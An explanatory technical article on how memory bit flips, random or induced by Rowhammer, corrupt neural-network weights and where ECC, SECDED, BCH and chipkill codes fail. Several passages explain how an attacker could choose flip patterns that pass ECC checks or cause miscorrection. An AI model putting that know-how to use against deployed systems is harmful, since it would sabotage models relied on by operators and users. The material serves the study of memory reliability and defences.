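# Error-correcting codes and memory faults in deployed neural networks: what ECC guarantees, and why DDR5 on-die ECC does not stop targeted bit flips

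## Model weights in memory and the faults that change them

A trained neural network is stored in memory as a long list of numbers called weights, each encoded as a short string of bits. Each time someone uses the network, which is called inference, a processor reads the weights from memory and combines them with the input. Occasionally a stored bit flips from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, although no program wrote to it. Because inference only reads the weights, nothing overwrites the error, and the network keeps computing with the wrong weight until someone reloads the model.

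Error-correcting codes (ECC) are the standard remedy for bit flips. ECC memory stores extra check bits with each block of data, and a decoder uses them to find and correct a small, fixed number of flips per block. This works well when flips are rare and scattered, but less well when several land in one block because a shared part of the chip failed or an attacker caused them.

### Where the weights sit

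A model with eight billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, and 4 GB at 4 bits. Processor caches are usually far too small for that. The largest cache on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, holds 40 MB. The weights of any sizeable model therefore sit in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary main memory of computers.

The type of DRAM that holds the weights depends on the machine. A server that runs the model on its CPU keeps them in DDR5, on removable modules. *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (2026), a tutorial from Rambus, which designs memory interfaces, explains that removable modules let technicians make replacements in the field and owners add capacity, though the sockets make clean signalling harder. One server in the tutorial has eight DDR5 modules and a peak bandwidth of 307 GB per second, so it could read the whole 16 GB model at most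 about 19 times a second. A language model typically reads most of its weights for every word fragment it produces.

GPUs carry faster memory for this reason. The A100 has 40 GB of HBM2 (high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM dies mounted beside the processor), while the related A40 has 48 GB of GDDR6, the type common on graphics cards. More recent accelerators hold much more, such as AMD's Instinct MI355X with 288 GB of HBM3E. DDR5 still matters in these machines because the software often loads the model into main memory before copying it to the GPU, and a copy may remain there in main memory.

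Phones and small edge boards use LPDDR, a low-power DRAM. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cerberus* that LPDDR, like HBM, delivers all the data of a memory channel from a single device, so one defect can compromise the whole channel. A DDR module spreads the data over several chips and, with a suitable error-correcting code, can survive the loss of one.

Microcontrollers, the cheap processors in sensors and appliances, usually have no DRAM. They store model weights in flash, which keeps its contents without power, or in SRAM, a fast memory that needs no refreshing. Radiation and low voltage can flip bits in these memories too, but the DRAM mechanisms described below do not apply to them.

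### What one flip does to one number

Training mostly uses floating-point numbers. For inference, developers often convert the weights to small integers, which saves memory and reduces accuracy only slightly. A bit flip affects the two kinds of number very differently.

An int8 weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor to get the real value. If the scale is 0.01 and the weight is 0.5, the memory holds the integer 50, or 00110010 in binary. The top bit counts for −128 in the usual signed encoding, so flipping it turns 50 into −78, and the weight becomes −0.78. That is a large error for one weight, but a single flip can never move an int8 weight by more than 128 steps, half the range of the format. In int4, which has sixteen levels, the top bit is worth eight steps, also half the range.

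Floating-point numbers have no such ceiling. They consist of a sign bit *s*, an exponent *e* and a fraction *m*, and for ordinary values the number is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

where the bias is a constant of the format. The format float16 has five exponent bits, ten fraction bits and a bias of 15. The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so the stored exponent is 14, or 01110. Flip the top exponent bit and it reads 11110, which is 30. The weight is now 2^15, or 32,768.

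*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting neural networks in GPU memory, gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit *p*, counted from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^p). For the top exponent bit of float16, *p* is 4 and the factor is 65,536. Bfloat16 also has 16 bits, but eight of them are exponent bits, so *p* reaches 7 and the factor is 2^128.

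| Format | 0.5 as stored | After one flip | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| int8, scale 0.01 | 00110010 | 10110010 | −0.78 |
| float16 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| bfloat16 | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The other bits of a floating-point weight are much less dangerous. As Ko and colleagues show for bfloat16, a flip in the fraction changes the value by at most half its size, and a flip of the sign bit by exactly twice its size. Direction matters as well. An exponent bit that goes from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, so the error never exceeds the weight itself, whereas a change from 0 to 1 enlarges it. Unfortunately the top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, and trained weights are mostly well below that. For them the worst bit can only flip the harmful way. (A float16 weight between 1 and 2 becomes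 infinity or "not a number", which is no better.)

Some recent accelerators support eight-bit floating point. In the variant with four exponent bits, a single bit flip can change a weight by a factor of up to 256. In the variant with five, the maximum is 65,536, the same as in float16. How much a corrupted weight harms the model depends on where it is in the network.

### Rows, refresh and Rowhammer

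All DRAM stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. *Revisiting RowHammer* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes the layout. Each capacitor and the transistor that connects it to a wire for reading and writing form a cell, and cells that share one control wire form a row. To read or write data, the memory controller, the part of the processor that issues commands to the memory, must first activate an entire row. The chip copies the row's contents into a row buffer, and the controller then reads or writes a piece of that buffer, typically 32 or 64 bytes. A 64-byte piece holds 32 float16 weights. The controller has to close the row before it can activate another in the same bank, which is a section of the chip with its own row buffer.

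Capacitors leak, and while some cells hold their charge for hours, others hold it only for milliseconds, so the controller refreshes every row at fixed intervals, typically 32 or 64 milliseconds. *DiscoRD* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refresh command goes out every 3.9 or 7.8 microseconds and covers several rows, so a full round takes roughly 8,200 commands. A refresh restores whatever value the cell appears to hold, so if a bit has already flipped, the refresh preserves the wrong value.

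Activating a row also disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. In normal use, the next refresh restores the charge before any bits flip. But if a program activates the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip, even though the program never accessed that cell's address. This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers first analysed it rigorously in 2014. A related effect, RowPress, comes from keeping a row open for a long time and needs fewer activations.

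Smaller cells are easier to disturb. In *Revisiting RowHammer*, Kim, Patel and colleagues tested 1,580 chips with every defence they could disable turned off, and counted how many times they had to activate each of the two neighbouring rows before the first bit flipped. The lowest count fell from 69,200 in older DDR3 chips to 22,400 in newer ones, from 17,500 to 10,000 in DDR4, and from 16,800 to 4,800 in LPDDR4. The team could not disable the ECC built into the LPDDR4 chips, so the flips they recorded there were ones it had failed to correct.

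The activation threshold for bit flips also varies between measurements of the same row. Olgun and colleagues tested almost 318,000 rows on 212 DDR4 chips, measuring each row a thousand times. To prevent all the flips they saw in repeated tests, they needed a safety margin of 21% below the lowest threshold from a single measurement. The weakest row in one measurement could rank 213th in the next. Manufacturers do not publish these thresholds, so anyone designing a defence that counts activations has to guess at a margin.

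The usual defence, target row refresh (TRR), nonetheless relies on counting activations. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that TRR uses a set of counters to track a small number of heavily used rows. When a count reaches a threshold, the system refreshes the neighbouring rows before a bit has time to flip. However, there are far more rows than counters, the makers keep their selection rules secret, and researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that the counters miss. Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, found considerably fewer blind spots in the TRR of DDR5 than in that of DDR4, but some remain.

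### Accidents and attacks

Most of the argument about ECC depends on whether a memory fault is random or targeted. A random fault has a physical cause, such as radiation, ageing or low voltage, whereas an attacker causes a targeted flip at a chosen location.

Random faults, which occur without an attacker, can corrupt several bits at once. In *Cerberus*, Kim and colleagues describe a shift in modern DRAM from one-off upsets to permanent or intermittent defects, many of them in circuits shared by a group of cells. When a shared driver circuit fails in DDR5, it can corrupt up to 16 bits in one access. Ko and colleagues report 32 bits for the equivalent failure in HBM3. A code that repairs one bit per block cannot correct such errors.

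Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, collected the ECC reports of 10,693 GPUs in three American supercomputers. In 326 days of logs from the largest, Perlmutter, 344 of its 7,604 A100s (4.5%) had at least one single-bit error, which the hardware corrected, and 35 (0.46%) had at least one double-bit error, which it could only detect. Those 344 GPUs logged about 7 million single-bit errors in total, 1.4 million of them on one day. Of the 35 GPUs with double-bit errors, 29 also had single-bit errors, so a corrected error is some warning of an uncorrectable one.

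Error rates from one system do not transfer easily to another. Zhu and colleagues found that double-bit errors per GPU differed more than 2,500-fold between two of their three systems, although both used the same generation of hardware. A few faulty GPUs can account for most of the errors in such a count.

The second study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), covers the newer H100, which has HBM3 memory. It uses 11.7 million GPU-hours of logs from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. An uncorrectable memory error occurred about once every 283,271 hours per A100 and once every 88,768 hours per H100. At that rate, a single H100 would average one error in ten years, and a thousand of them would average one in under four days. Cui and colleagues suspect that the main reason for the difference is the H100's larger memory, 96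 GB against 40 GB, and per gigabyte the gap shrinks to 24%. The comparison rests on only 34 errors for the A100 and 24 for the H100, and the H100 data cover just 146 days of early operation, so the ratio could easily change.

Meta's training of Llama 3, which Ko and colleagues cite, provides a rough check on the Delta rate. Uncorrectable HBM3 errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or once every 18 hours. That is one interruption per 295,000 GPU-hours, about a third of the rate on Delta. A factor of three is not surprising, because the Delta rate counts logged errors rather than interruptions.

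For ordinary server memory, Ko and colleagues cite a rate of 0.07 errors per memory device per month in a ByteDance fleet of 100,000 DDR4 servers, compared with 35 for HBM2 in accelerators at Huawei, though they warn that the platforms and workloads differ. Even the lower rate adds up across a large fleet. In *RAIDDR*, a Microsoft post on memory for its cloud, Grunzke (2026) writes that even very rare DRAM faults produce an unacceptable number of errors when there are enough machines.

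All the GPU logs record only the errors that ECC detects. They omit any fault that escapes detection and causes the memory to deliver wrong data without reporting an error, which is called silent corruption.

None of these figures measures the risk from attacks. A random flip in a float16 weight has a one in sixteen chance of hitting the top exponent bit, but an attacker can aim for that bit. In Google's account of the method, the attacker first finds cells that flip reliably, then gets another program to put its data in them. The attacker must be able to run code on the same machine and find suitable cells, since only some cells in a chip flip at all. Someone who has met those conditions can repeat the flip, or add a second one in the same block, however low the fault rates in the fleet logs are.

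### Where a code can sit

Engineers can put ECC at several points between the memory cell and the model:

- **In the memory chip.** On-die ECC computes and stores its check bits inside the DRAM chip, where the processor cannot see them.
- **On the link.** Link ECC, or a simpler checksum, catches errors that arise while data travel between the chip and the controller.
- **In the memory controller.** System-level ECC checks the data as they reach the CPU or GPU; servers have it on by default, according to Google, but makers of low-cost and low-power devices often leave it out.
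- **In software.** A program can store check bits for blocks of weights and verify them itself, at the cost of some computing time.
- **In the weights.** In-place ECC hides the check bits in parts of the weights that the model can spare, so it needs no extra memory.

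## What an error-correcting code guarantees, and what happens beyond its limit

An error-correcting code works the same way wherever it is implemented. An encoder computes a few check bits from the data and stores them with it. When the data is read, a decoder recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A mismatch shows that something has changed, and if the check bits are well chosen, it also shows where the change occurred.

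Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, set out the codes on which most ECC memory still relies. One of his examples was a pair of relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. On a typical day, two or three of their 8,900 relays failed. Self-checking circuits detected the failures, but the machines ran unattended at night and at weekends, so computations often halted. A machine that could correct the error would continue the computation.

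### Codewords and the distance between them

An encoder takes *k* data bits, adds *r* check bits and stores the *n* = *k* + *r* bits as a codeword. Engineers write the size of a code as (*n*, *k*), so a (72,64) code keeps 64 data bits in a 72-bit codeword. Only 2^k of the 2^n possible strings of *n* bits are valid codewords, so any other string in memory must be the result of an error.

The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, or equivalently the number of flips that turn one into the other. The distance *d* of a whole code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords, and it determines how many flips the code can correct:

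a code can correct any *t* flips in a codeword if d ≥ 2t + 1

When *t* bits of a codeword flip, the damaged string is *t* steps from the original. If every other codeword is at least 2*t* + 1 steps from the original, each is at least *t* + 1 steps from the damaged string, so a decoder that picks the closest codeword recovers the original. If the minimum distance *d* between codewords is only 2*t*, the damaged string can be halfway between two codewords and could have come from either. The decoder can then detect the error but cannot reliably correct it.

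| Distance *d* | What a decoder can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Detect one flip |
| 3 | Correct one flip |
| 4 | Correct one flip and detect two |
| 5 | Correct two flips |

Designers can trade correction for detection without changing the stored bits. As Hamming points out, a decoder for a code of distance 5 can correct two flips, or correct one and detect three, or correct none and detect four.

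### How many check bits one correction needs

A single-error-correcting (SEC) code needs distance 3. Its decoder has to tell apart *k* + *r* + 1 situations, namely a flip in any one of the *k* + *r* positions, or no flip at all. With *r* check bits there are 2^r possible results, so the condition is

2^r ≥ k + r + 1

Four data bits need three check bits, which give 8 results, just enough for the 4 + 3 + 1 situations. For 64 data bits the minimum is seven, because six check bits give only 64 results for 71 situations. For 128 data bits it is eight, which gives the (136,128) code used inside DDR5 chips. Long codewords save memory because doubling the data from 64 to 128 bits requires only one more check bit, but the code can still correct only one wrong bit in a codeword that holds twice as much data.

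Hamming also gave a construction that reaches this minimum. Positions in the codeword are numbered from 1. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) hold check bits, and the rest hold data. The check bit at position 1 covers every position whose number in binary ends in 1, the check bit at position 2 covers those with a 1 in the second place from the right, and so on. The encoder sets each check bit so that the positions it covers, including its own, contain an even number of ones.

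### A small code worked by hand

The (7,4) code has room for four data bits, enough for one int4 weight. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and there are three checks:

- **Check 1** covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- **Check 2** covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- **Check 4** covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

For example, the weight −4 is 1100 in the usual signed encoding, so positions 3 and 5 hold a 1, and positions 6 and 7 hold a 0. Check 1 covers two ones, so position 1 gets a 0. Checks 2 and 4 each cover a single one, at positions 3 and 5 respectively, so positions 2 and 4 each get a 1. The stored codeword is 0111100.

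If the bit at position 5 now flips, the memory holds 0111000. Check 1 now covers one 1, an odd number, so it fails. Check 2 covers two and passes. Check 4 covers one and fails. Writing 1 for a failed check and 0 for a passed one, in the order 4, 2, 1, gives 101, which is binary for 5. This string, called the syndrome, gives the position of the flip. The decoder flips position 5 back and returns the data bits 1100.

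The same calculation takes one line of matrix arithmetic. Let *H* be the matrix whose columns are the position numbers in binary:

```
0 0 0 1 1 1 1
0 1 1 0 0 1 1
1 0 1 0 1 0 1
```

For a string *c′* read from memory, the syndrome is *s* = *Hc′*, with all sums taken modulo 2. A valid codeword *c* gives *Hc* = 0. If *e* is the pattern of flips, with a 1 in every flipped position, then *c′* = *c* + *e* and

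s = H(c + e) = He

So the syndrome depends only on which positions flipped, whatever data the codeword holds.

The method fails when two bits flip. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, the syndrome is 101 plus 110 modulo 2, which is 011, or 3. The decoder then flips position 3, which was correct. This wrong repair is called a miscorrection. Without ECC, the two flips would have changed the weight from −4 to −6. After the miscorrection the weight is 2, three times as far from the correct value.

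| Flipped positions | String in memory | Syndrome | Decoder's action | Data delivered | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0111100 | 000 | None | 1100 | −4 |
| 5 | 0111000 | 101 (5) | Flips position 5 | 1100 | −4 |
| 5, 6 | 0111010 | 011 (3) | Flips position 3 | 0010 | 2 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0111011 | 100 (4) | Flips position 4 | 1011 | −5 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 0101010 | 000 | None | 0010 | 2 |

The last row shows the worst outcome. The three flips turn one valid codeword into another, so all the checks pass and the memory returns a wrong weight without reporting an error. Of the 35 ways to choose three positions out of seven, seven have this effect. The other 28 cause the decoder to flip a fourth bit by mistake.

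In the (7,4) code, every pair of flips causes a miscorrection. Each of the 16 codewords has seven neighbours one flip away, and together the codewords and their neighbours make up all 128 seven-bit strings. A codeword with two flipped bits is therefore always one flip from a wrong codeword. Larger codes usually leave some strings more than one flip from any codeword. A (71,64) code has 128 possible syndromes but only 71 positions, so two flips sometimes produce a syndrome that matches no position, and the decoder can then report an error. This depends on which two bits flipped, so an SEC code does not reliably detect double flips.

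Patel (2022), in *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes*, adds that the syndrome may point to one of the flipped bits, so the decoder repairs that bit and leaves the others wrong. In an SEC code this takes at least four flips, three of which cancel out in the syndrome. The result also depends on the arrangement of the columns of *H*, which manufacturers may choose for speed or chip area. The same flips can therefore produce different data in two chips with codes of the same size.

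Patel, Oliveira and Mutlu (2021) show in *HARP* that a decoder that corrects up to *N* flips can add at most *N* new errors to a codeword. But different combinations of flips can cause new errors in different positions. If a codeword contains three unreliable cells, the decoder's output can have wrong bits in up to seven positions: the three cells, plus a different healthy position for each of the four combinations of two or three flips.

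### The extra bit that makes SECDED

One more check bit removes the ambiguity between one flip and two. It covers the entire codeword and makes the total number of ones even. A single flip makes the total odd, and a second flip makes it even again. The decoder can therefore follow simple rules:

- **Even total, zero syndrome:** accept the data.
- **Odd total:** assume one flip and correct the position that the syndrome names. A zero syndrome means that the extra bit itself flipped.
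- **Even total, non-zero syndrome:** report an uncorrectable error.

The distance is now 4, and the code is single-error-correcting and double-error-detecting (SECDED). The int4 weight −4 becomes 01111000, with the new parity bit at the end. When positions 5 and 6 flip, the syndrome is still 3, but the number of 1s is even, so the decoder reports the error without flipping position 3.

Adding seven check bits plus one more to 64 data bits gives the (72,64) code. SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection) is still typical of commodity ECC memory, according to *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026). When the memory controller finds an uncorrectable error, it raises a machine-check exception, a hardware alarm that the operating system can log and act on. This usually interrupts a deployed model, which is much safer than letting it run with a wrong weight.

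Three flips defeat SECDED because they make the overall parity odd, so the decoder treats them as a single flip. If positions 3, 5 and 6 of the example flip, the syndrome is zero and the decoder wrongly flips the eighth bit. It then delivers 0010, the weight 2, and any log shows a successful correction. If the eighth bit was also flipped in memory, the result is a valid codeword and nothing appears in the log.

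In the (72,64) version, the decoder detects some triple flips. An odd number of flips can produce 128 possible syndromes, 72 of which correspond to a single bit position. If triple flips were spread evenly over these syndromes, the decoder would miscorrect slightly more than half of them and report the rest. The actual share depends on the arrangement of *H*.

### What the guarantee covers

A SECDED decoder returns the original data if at most one bit of the codeword is wrong, and reports an error if exactly two are. It guarantees nothing if three or more are wrong. These guarantees depend only on the number of flips per codeword, not on which bits flip or who flipped them.

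The decoder can always correct a single flip in a codeword, even if an attacker chose to flip the top exponent bit of the model's most important weight. In principle, it could repair one flip in every codeword of the model, or hundreds of millions of flips in total.

The guarantee applies to each codeword separately, so three flips in one codeword can get through even if every other bit in the machine is correct. Whether ECC works therefore depends much more on how the flips are distributed across codewords than on their total number. The code also protects every bit equally, although some bits of a weight matter far more than others.

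### Random flips in a model with seven billion weights

If the flips are independent, it is easy to calculate how often two land in the same codeword. Take a model with seven billion int8 weights under (72,64) SECDED. The weights occupy 56 billion bits, which makes 875 million codewords. Suppose that each stored bit is wrong with probability *p*, regardless of the others. A codeword has 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of positions, and both bits of a given pair are wrong with probability p². For small *p*, the expected number of codewords with two or more flips is about

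8.75 × 10^8 × 2,556 × p²

The same reasoning works for three flips, with 59,640 possible triples and p³.

| Bit error rate *p* | Flipped weight bits without ECC | Codewords with two or more flips | Codewords with three or more flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 56,000 | about 2 | 0.00005 |
| 10^−5 | 560,000 | about 220 | 0.05 |
| 10^−4 | 5.6 million | about 22,000 | about 50 |

At an error rate of one bit in a million, an unprotected model would contain about 56,000 flips. With SECDED, the decoder would be unable to repair only about two codewords, and it would almost certainly detect the errors in both. Silent corruption requires at least three flips in one codeword, which would occur in only about one such model in 20,000.

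The protection weakens quickly as *p* rises. If *p* increases tenfold, double flips become a hundred times as common and triple flips a thousand times as common. At 10^−4, SECDED is no longer adequate even for random faults. Patel and colleagues cite predictions that raw cell error rates in future DRAM will exceed this level, which is one reason for interest in additional repair mechanisms.

Working server memory has a far lower error rate than any in the table. If each error were a single wrong bit in a chip of several billion bits, the ByteDance fleet's 0.07 errors per device per month would amount to well under one wrong bit in ten billion.

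Flips in the weights of a running model accumulate, so two flips can land in the same codeword even if they happen weeks apart. Scrubbing limits this accumulation. The memory controller reads the memory in the background and writes the corrected data back. If flips would accumulate to a rate of *p* over a month without scrubbing, and the controller scrubs the memory *m* times in that month, each interval contributes (p/m)² to the rate of double flips, and the total falls from p² to p²/m. Scrubbing thirty times a month therefore cuts double flips by a factor of thirty. Scrubbing cannot repair a defective cell, which can fail again after its data is corrected.

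All these numbers assume that bit errors are independent. At *p* = 10^−6, a codeword with one wrong bit then has a 71-in-a-million chance of containing another. If instead one fault in a thousand damaged two bits of the same codeword, 56,000 faults would leave 56 uncorrectable codewords, rather than the two expected from the formula.

Patel and colleagues also assume that errors are independent. They argue that chipmakers regard isolated single-bit errors as the main problem with shrinking DRAM cells, and that other mechanisms, such as chipkill, handle correlated errors. Their argument is reasonable for weak cells but less convincing for faults in shared circuits, which can corrupt 16 bits of a DDR5 access at once.

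### Why an attacker is different

An attacker tries to put several flips in one codeword, which the calculation treats as rare. *ALARM* (2022), a paper on Rowhammer defences, observes that people have generally discussed ECC memory without stating an error model. The implicit assumption is that natural causes such as radiation flip bits independently. Rowhammer flips are strongly correlated because they depend on which rows the attacker activates.

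The flips also tend to be close together. The bits of a codeword come from the same row, or from matching rows in several chips that the controller activates together, so hammering disturbs them all at once. *RowHammer* (2019), a retrospective, reports that the first study in 2014 already found blocks with two or more flips. Later, *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) reported up to seven flips in 64 data bits from hammering, and *RowPress* (2023) reported up to 25 from keeping rows open.

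An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can pass every check, because *s* = *He* is zero whenever the pattern of flips is itself a valid codeword. To find such patterns, the attacker needs to know *H* but not the weights. In a (72,64) code there are 1,028,790 ways to choose four positions. If these spread evenly over the 128 syndromes that an even number of flips can produce, about 8,000 of them give a zero syndrome. On the same assumption, about 32,000 of the 59,640 triples cause a miscorrection.

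Keeping *H* secret offers little protection, because Patel developed a test that determines a memory chip's exact code from the errors visible outside it. ECC check bits come from a fixed formula that uses no secret key and that anyone can evaluate, so they provide no cryptographic integrity. A message authentication code provides it by computing a tag from the data and a secret key, so someone without the key cannot predict which changes would leave the tag valid.

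SECDED is also not a strong check against heavy accidental damage. If a fault replaces a whole (72,64) codeword with random bits, all 256 combinations of check results are equally likely. One of them looks like a clean codeword and 72 look like a single flip, so the decoder accepts the random data or wrongly "corrects" one bit of it 73 times in 256, or about 29% of the time.

In practice, an attacker needs vulnerable cells in all the required positions of one codeword, and those cells must flip in the right direction. Hamburg, Linstadt and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling codes*, note that some DRAM bits flip more readily from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, depending on how the chip stores them. The stored weights therefore affect which cells can flip, even though they do not affect the syndrome.

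*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* explains that an attacker who tests memory for exploitable bit flips causes errors that the hardware can detect. Operators of ECC servers may therefore notice an attack while it is still being prepared, if someone monitors the error logs.

### Codes that correct more than one flip

BCH codes, named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, extend the single-error code to correct any chosen number of flips. For codewords of up to 2^m − 1 bits, correcting *t* flips takes at most *m* × *t* check bits. For 64 data bits, *m* is 7, so correcting two flips takes 14 check bits, and a fifteenth lets the code reliably detect three.

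This greatly improves protection against random faults. In the seven-billion-weight model at *p* = 10^−5, the expected number of uncorrectable codewords falls from about 220 to 0.07. It helps much less against an attacker, who now needs at least four flips in a codeword to cause undetected damage, where three could suffice before. Decoding also takes longer. In 2021, Patel and colleagues considered double-error-correcting BCH codes unlikely to be used in memory chips where every nanosecond of delay matters.

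Reed-Solomon codes count errors in symbols, which are groups of bits, often eight. A symbol counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong. The distance rule is the same as before, with symbols in place of bits, and correcting *t* symbols takes 2*t* check symbols. Hamburg and colleagues explain that this suits DRAM because when part of a chip fails, the damaged bits are close together in the data. Designers can align the symbols with the chip's data pins so that a failed pin spoils only one or two symbols.

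Chipkill, also called single-device data correction, corrects any errors that come from one memory chip. The name refers to this ability, which several codes can provide. Patel mentions an arrangement of ordinary SECDED codes in which each bit from a chip belongs to a different codeword. If the chip fails, each codeword has only one wrong bit, which SECDED can correct.

Reed-Solomon codes are more common in servers. In an example from Hamburg and colleagues, a DDR5 access reads eight bytes from each of ten chips. Of these 80 bytes, 64 are data and 16 are one-byte check symbols. The 16 check symbols can correct up to eight wrong bytes, which is the number one chip delivers. The wrong bytes can come from different chips, so this code can also repair up to eight bit flips scattered across a 64-byte block.

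Some chipkill designs are less robust. *RowPress* describes the conventional form, which corrects one symbol and detects two. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* concludes that this form gives no guarantee against Rowhammer flips, because they can occur in three or more chips at once. According to the same paper, a Reed-Solomon code for eight bytes of data would need at least seven check symbols to detect the seven flips it observed, and with seven check symbols it could correct only three flips. If each symbol were one byte, the check symbols would nearly double the memory required.

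Server makers sometimes weaken the code further to save space. Some Intel processors use part of the check-bit space for other information, such as ownership and cache status. In the DDR5 example, giving up one byte leaves 15 check symbols, which can correct only seven wrong bytes, so the code no longer guarantees recovery from a dead chip. A decoder can still try to recover the data, for instance by assuming that each chip in turn has failed and checking whether the remaining data are consistent with the code. This nearly always works, but any decoder that goes beyond the guaranteed limit must sometimes fail or miscorrect.

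Speed is another reason to accept a weaker code. Designers can split the 80 bytes into four 20-byte codewords, which are quicker to decode. Hamburg and colleagues warn that these handle scattered errors, the kind Rowhammer produces, badly because each codeword can correct only one or two wrong bytes. They also estimate that a code with larger, 16-bit symbols is about eight orders of magnitude less likely to miscorrect than the version with 15 one-byte check symbols, although it corrects errors on only three data pins.

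*Chip Guard ECC An Efficient, Low Latency Method* (Bennett, 2023) proposes a different design for the same ten DDR5 chips. Eight hold data, a ninth holds a 48-bit signature of the data and up to 16 bits of other information, and the tenth holds a parity bit for each bit position across the other nine. If one chip fails, the parity shows which bit positions are wrong but not which chip failed. The decoder therefore tries flipping those bits in each chip in turn and checks the result against the signature. It accepts the repair if exactly one chip gives a match and otherwise reports an uncorrectable error.

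Bennett puts the chance that a fault in several chips goes undetected at less than one in 10^12, and lists Rowhammer among the causes of such faults. That figure assumes the flips are effectively random with respect to the signature. But the signature is a fixed combination of data bits, with no secret key, so some patterns of flips must leave it unchanged, and anyone who knows the design can calculate them. Bennett's searches rule out the simplest such patterns, those made of five or fewer matching pairs of flips on different chips.

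A strong enough code could correct every pattern of flips seen so far, but it would take a lot of space and energy. *RowPress* considers the extreme case of using the (7,4) code throughout memory, which adds three check bits for every four data bits. A 64-bit word then consists of 16 codewords, so the decoder can correct at most 16 flips, one in each, and the RowPress experiments produced 25 in a single word. The 2019 retrospective argues against stronger codes because they use space and energy in every row of memory all the time, even though an attacker can hammer only a few rows at once.

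## How many flipped bits it takes to damage a model

A flip that gets past the error-correcting code may do no harm. An image classifier with int8 weights can lose less than one percentage point of accuracy after 100 random flips, while 13 well-chosen flips can reduce it to guessing. With floating-point weights, one flip can be enough to do that.

### Random flips

To study random faults, researchers usually take a trained model, flip each stored bit with a fixed probability and measure the accuracy again. Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020) did this in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a test set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy hardly changed at low bit error rates, then dropped steeply above a threshold. The same error rate did much more damage in some layers than in others.

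Other experiments indicate where the threshold lies. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits among the 93.5 million bits of weights in an int8 ResNet-18. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) flipped bits at much higher rates, in float16 weights and in an 8-bit fixed-point format similar to int8. Both teams measured accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes.

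| Model | Format | Bit error rate | Accuracy intact | Accuracy with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | int8 | about 10^−6 | 69.5% | about 69% |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit fixed point | 10^−4 | 66.9% | 32.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit fixed point | 10^−4 | 72.3% | 14.4% |
| ResNet-18 | float16, top exponent bit spared | 10^−3 | 69.8% | 23.5% |
| ResNet-50 | float16, top exponent bit spared | 10^−3 | 76.2% | 4.4% |

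An 8-bit ResNet-18 tolerates one wrong bit in a million but loses half its accuracy at one in ten thousand. These figures from Fuengfusin and Tamukoh are averages of ten runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points for the 8-bit ResNet-18. They also rescaled each layer so that its largest weight was 1, which tends to reduce the errors in layers with small weights, so a model without this rescaling might do worse.

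A small network can tolerate a higher rate. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) flipped 100 random bits in ResNet-20, whose int8 weights total only about 2.2 million bits. That is one wrong bit in 22,000, yet accuracy fell by less than 1%. By contrast, in *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) put the limit for an unprotected ResNet-50 at a bit error rate of 2 × 10^−7, or about 41 flips if its weights are int8. That is hard to reconcile with the other results unless their limit allows almost no loss of accuracy.

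Floating-point weights are far more fragile because of the top exponent bit. Rakin and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 with 32-bit floats began to malfunction after one flip in the top exponent bit of a random weight. The model has 11.7 million weights, so random faults at an error rate of 10^−7 flip about one such bit on average. In a model with eight billion weights, an error rate of about 10^−10 is enough to flip one on average.

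Fuengfusin and Tamukoh therefore assumed that some other mechanism protects the top exponent bit, and they never flipped it. With that bit protected, the floating-point models withstood faults better than the 8-bit models, which failed more often at a bit-flip rate of 10^−3, so the researchers tested the 8-bit models at 10^−4 instead. So most of the danger that random faults pose to a float16 model comes from one bit in each sixteen-bit number.

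The evidence for language models is much coarser. Rahaman and colleagues tested ten models with 82 million to 13 billion weights, stored as int8, at error rates of 1% to 8%. Every unprotected model collapsed even at 1%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, is 7.95 for an intact Llama-3.1-8B. It rose to between 100 and 100,000 in the larger damaged models and reached the measurement's ceiling of a million in the smaller ones. The damaged models did no better than guessing on multiple-choice tests.

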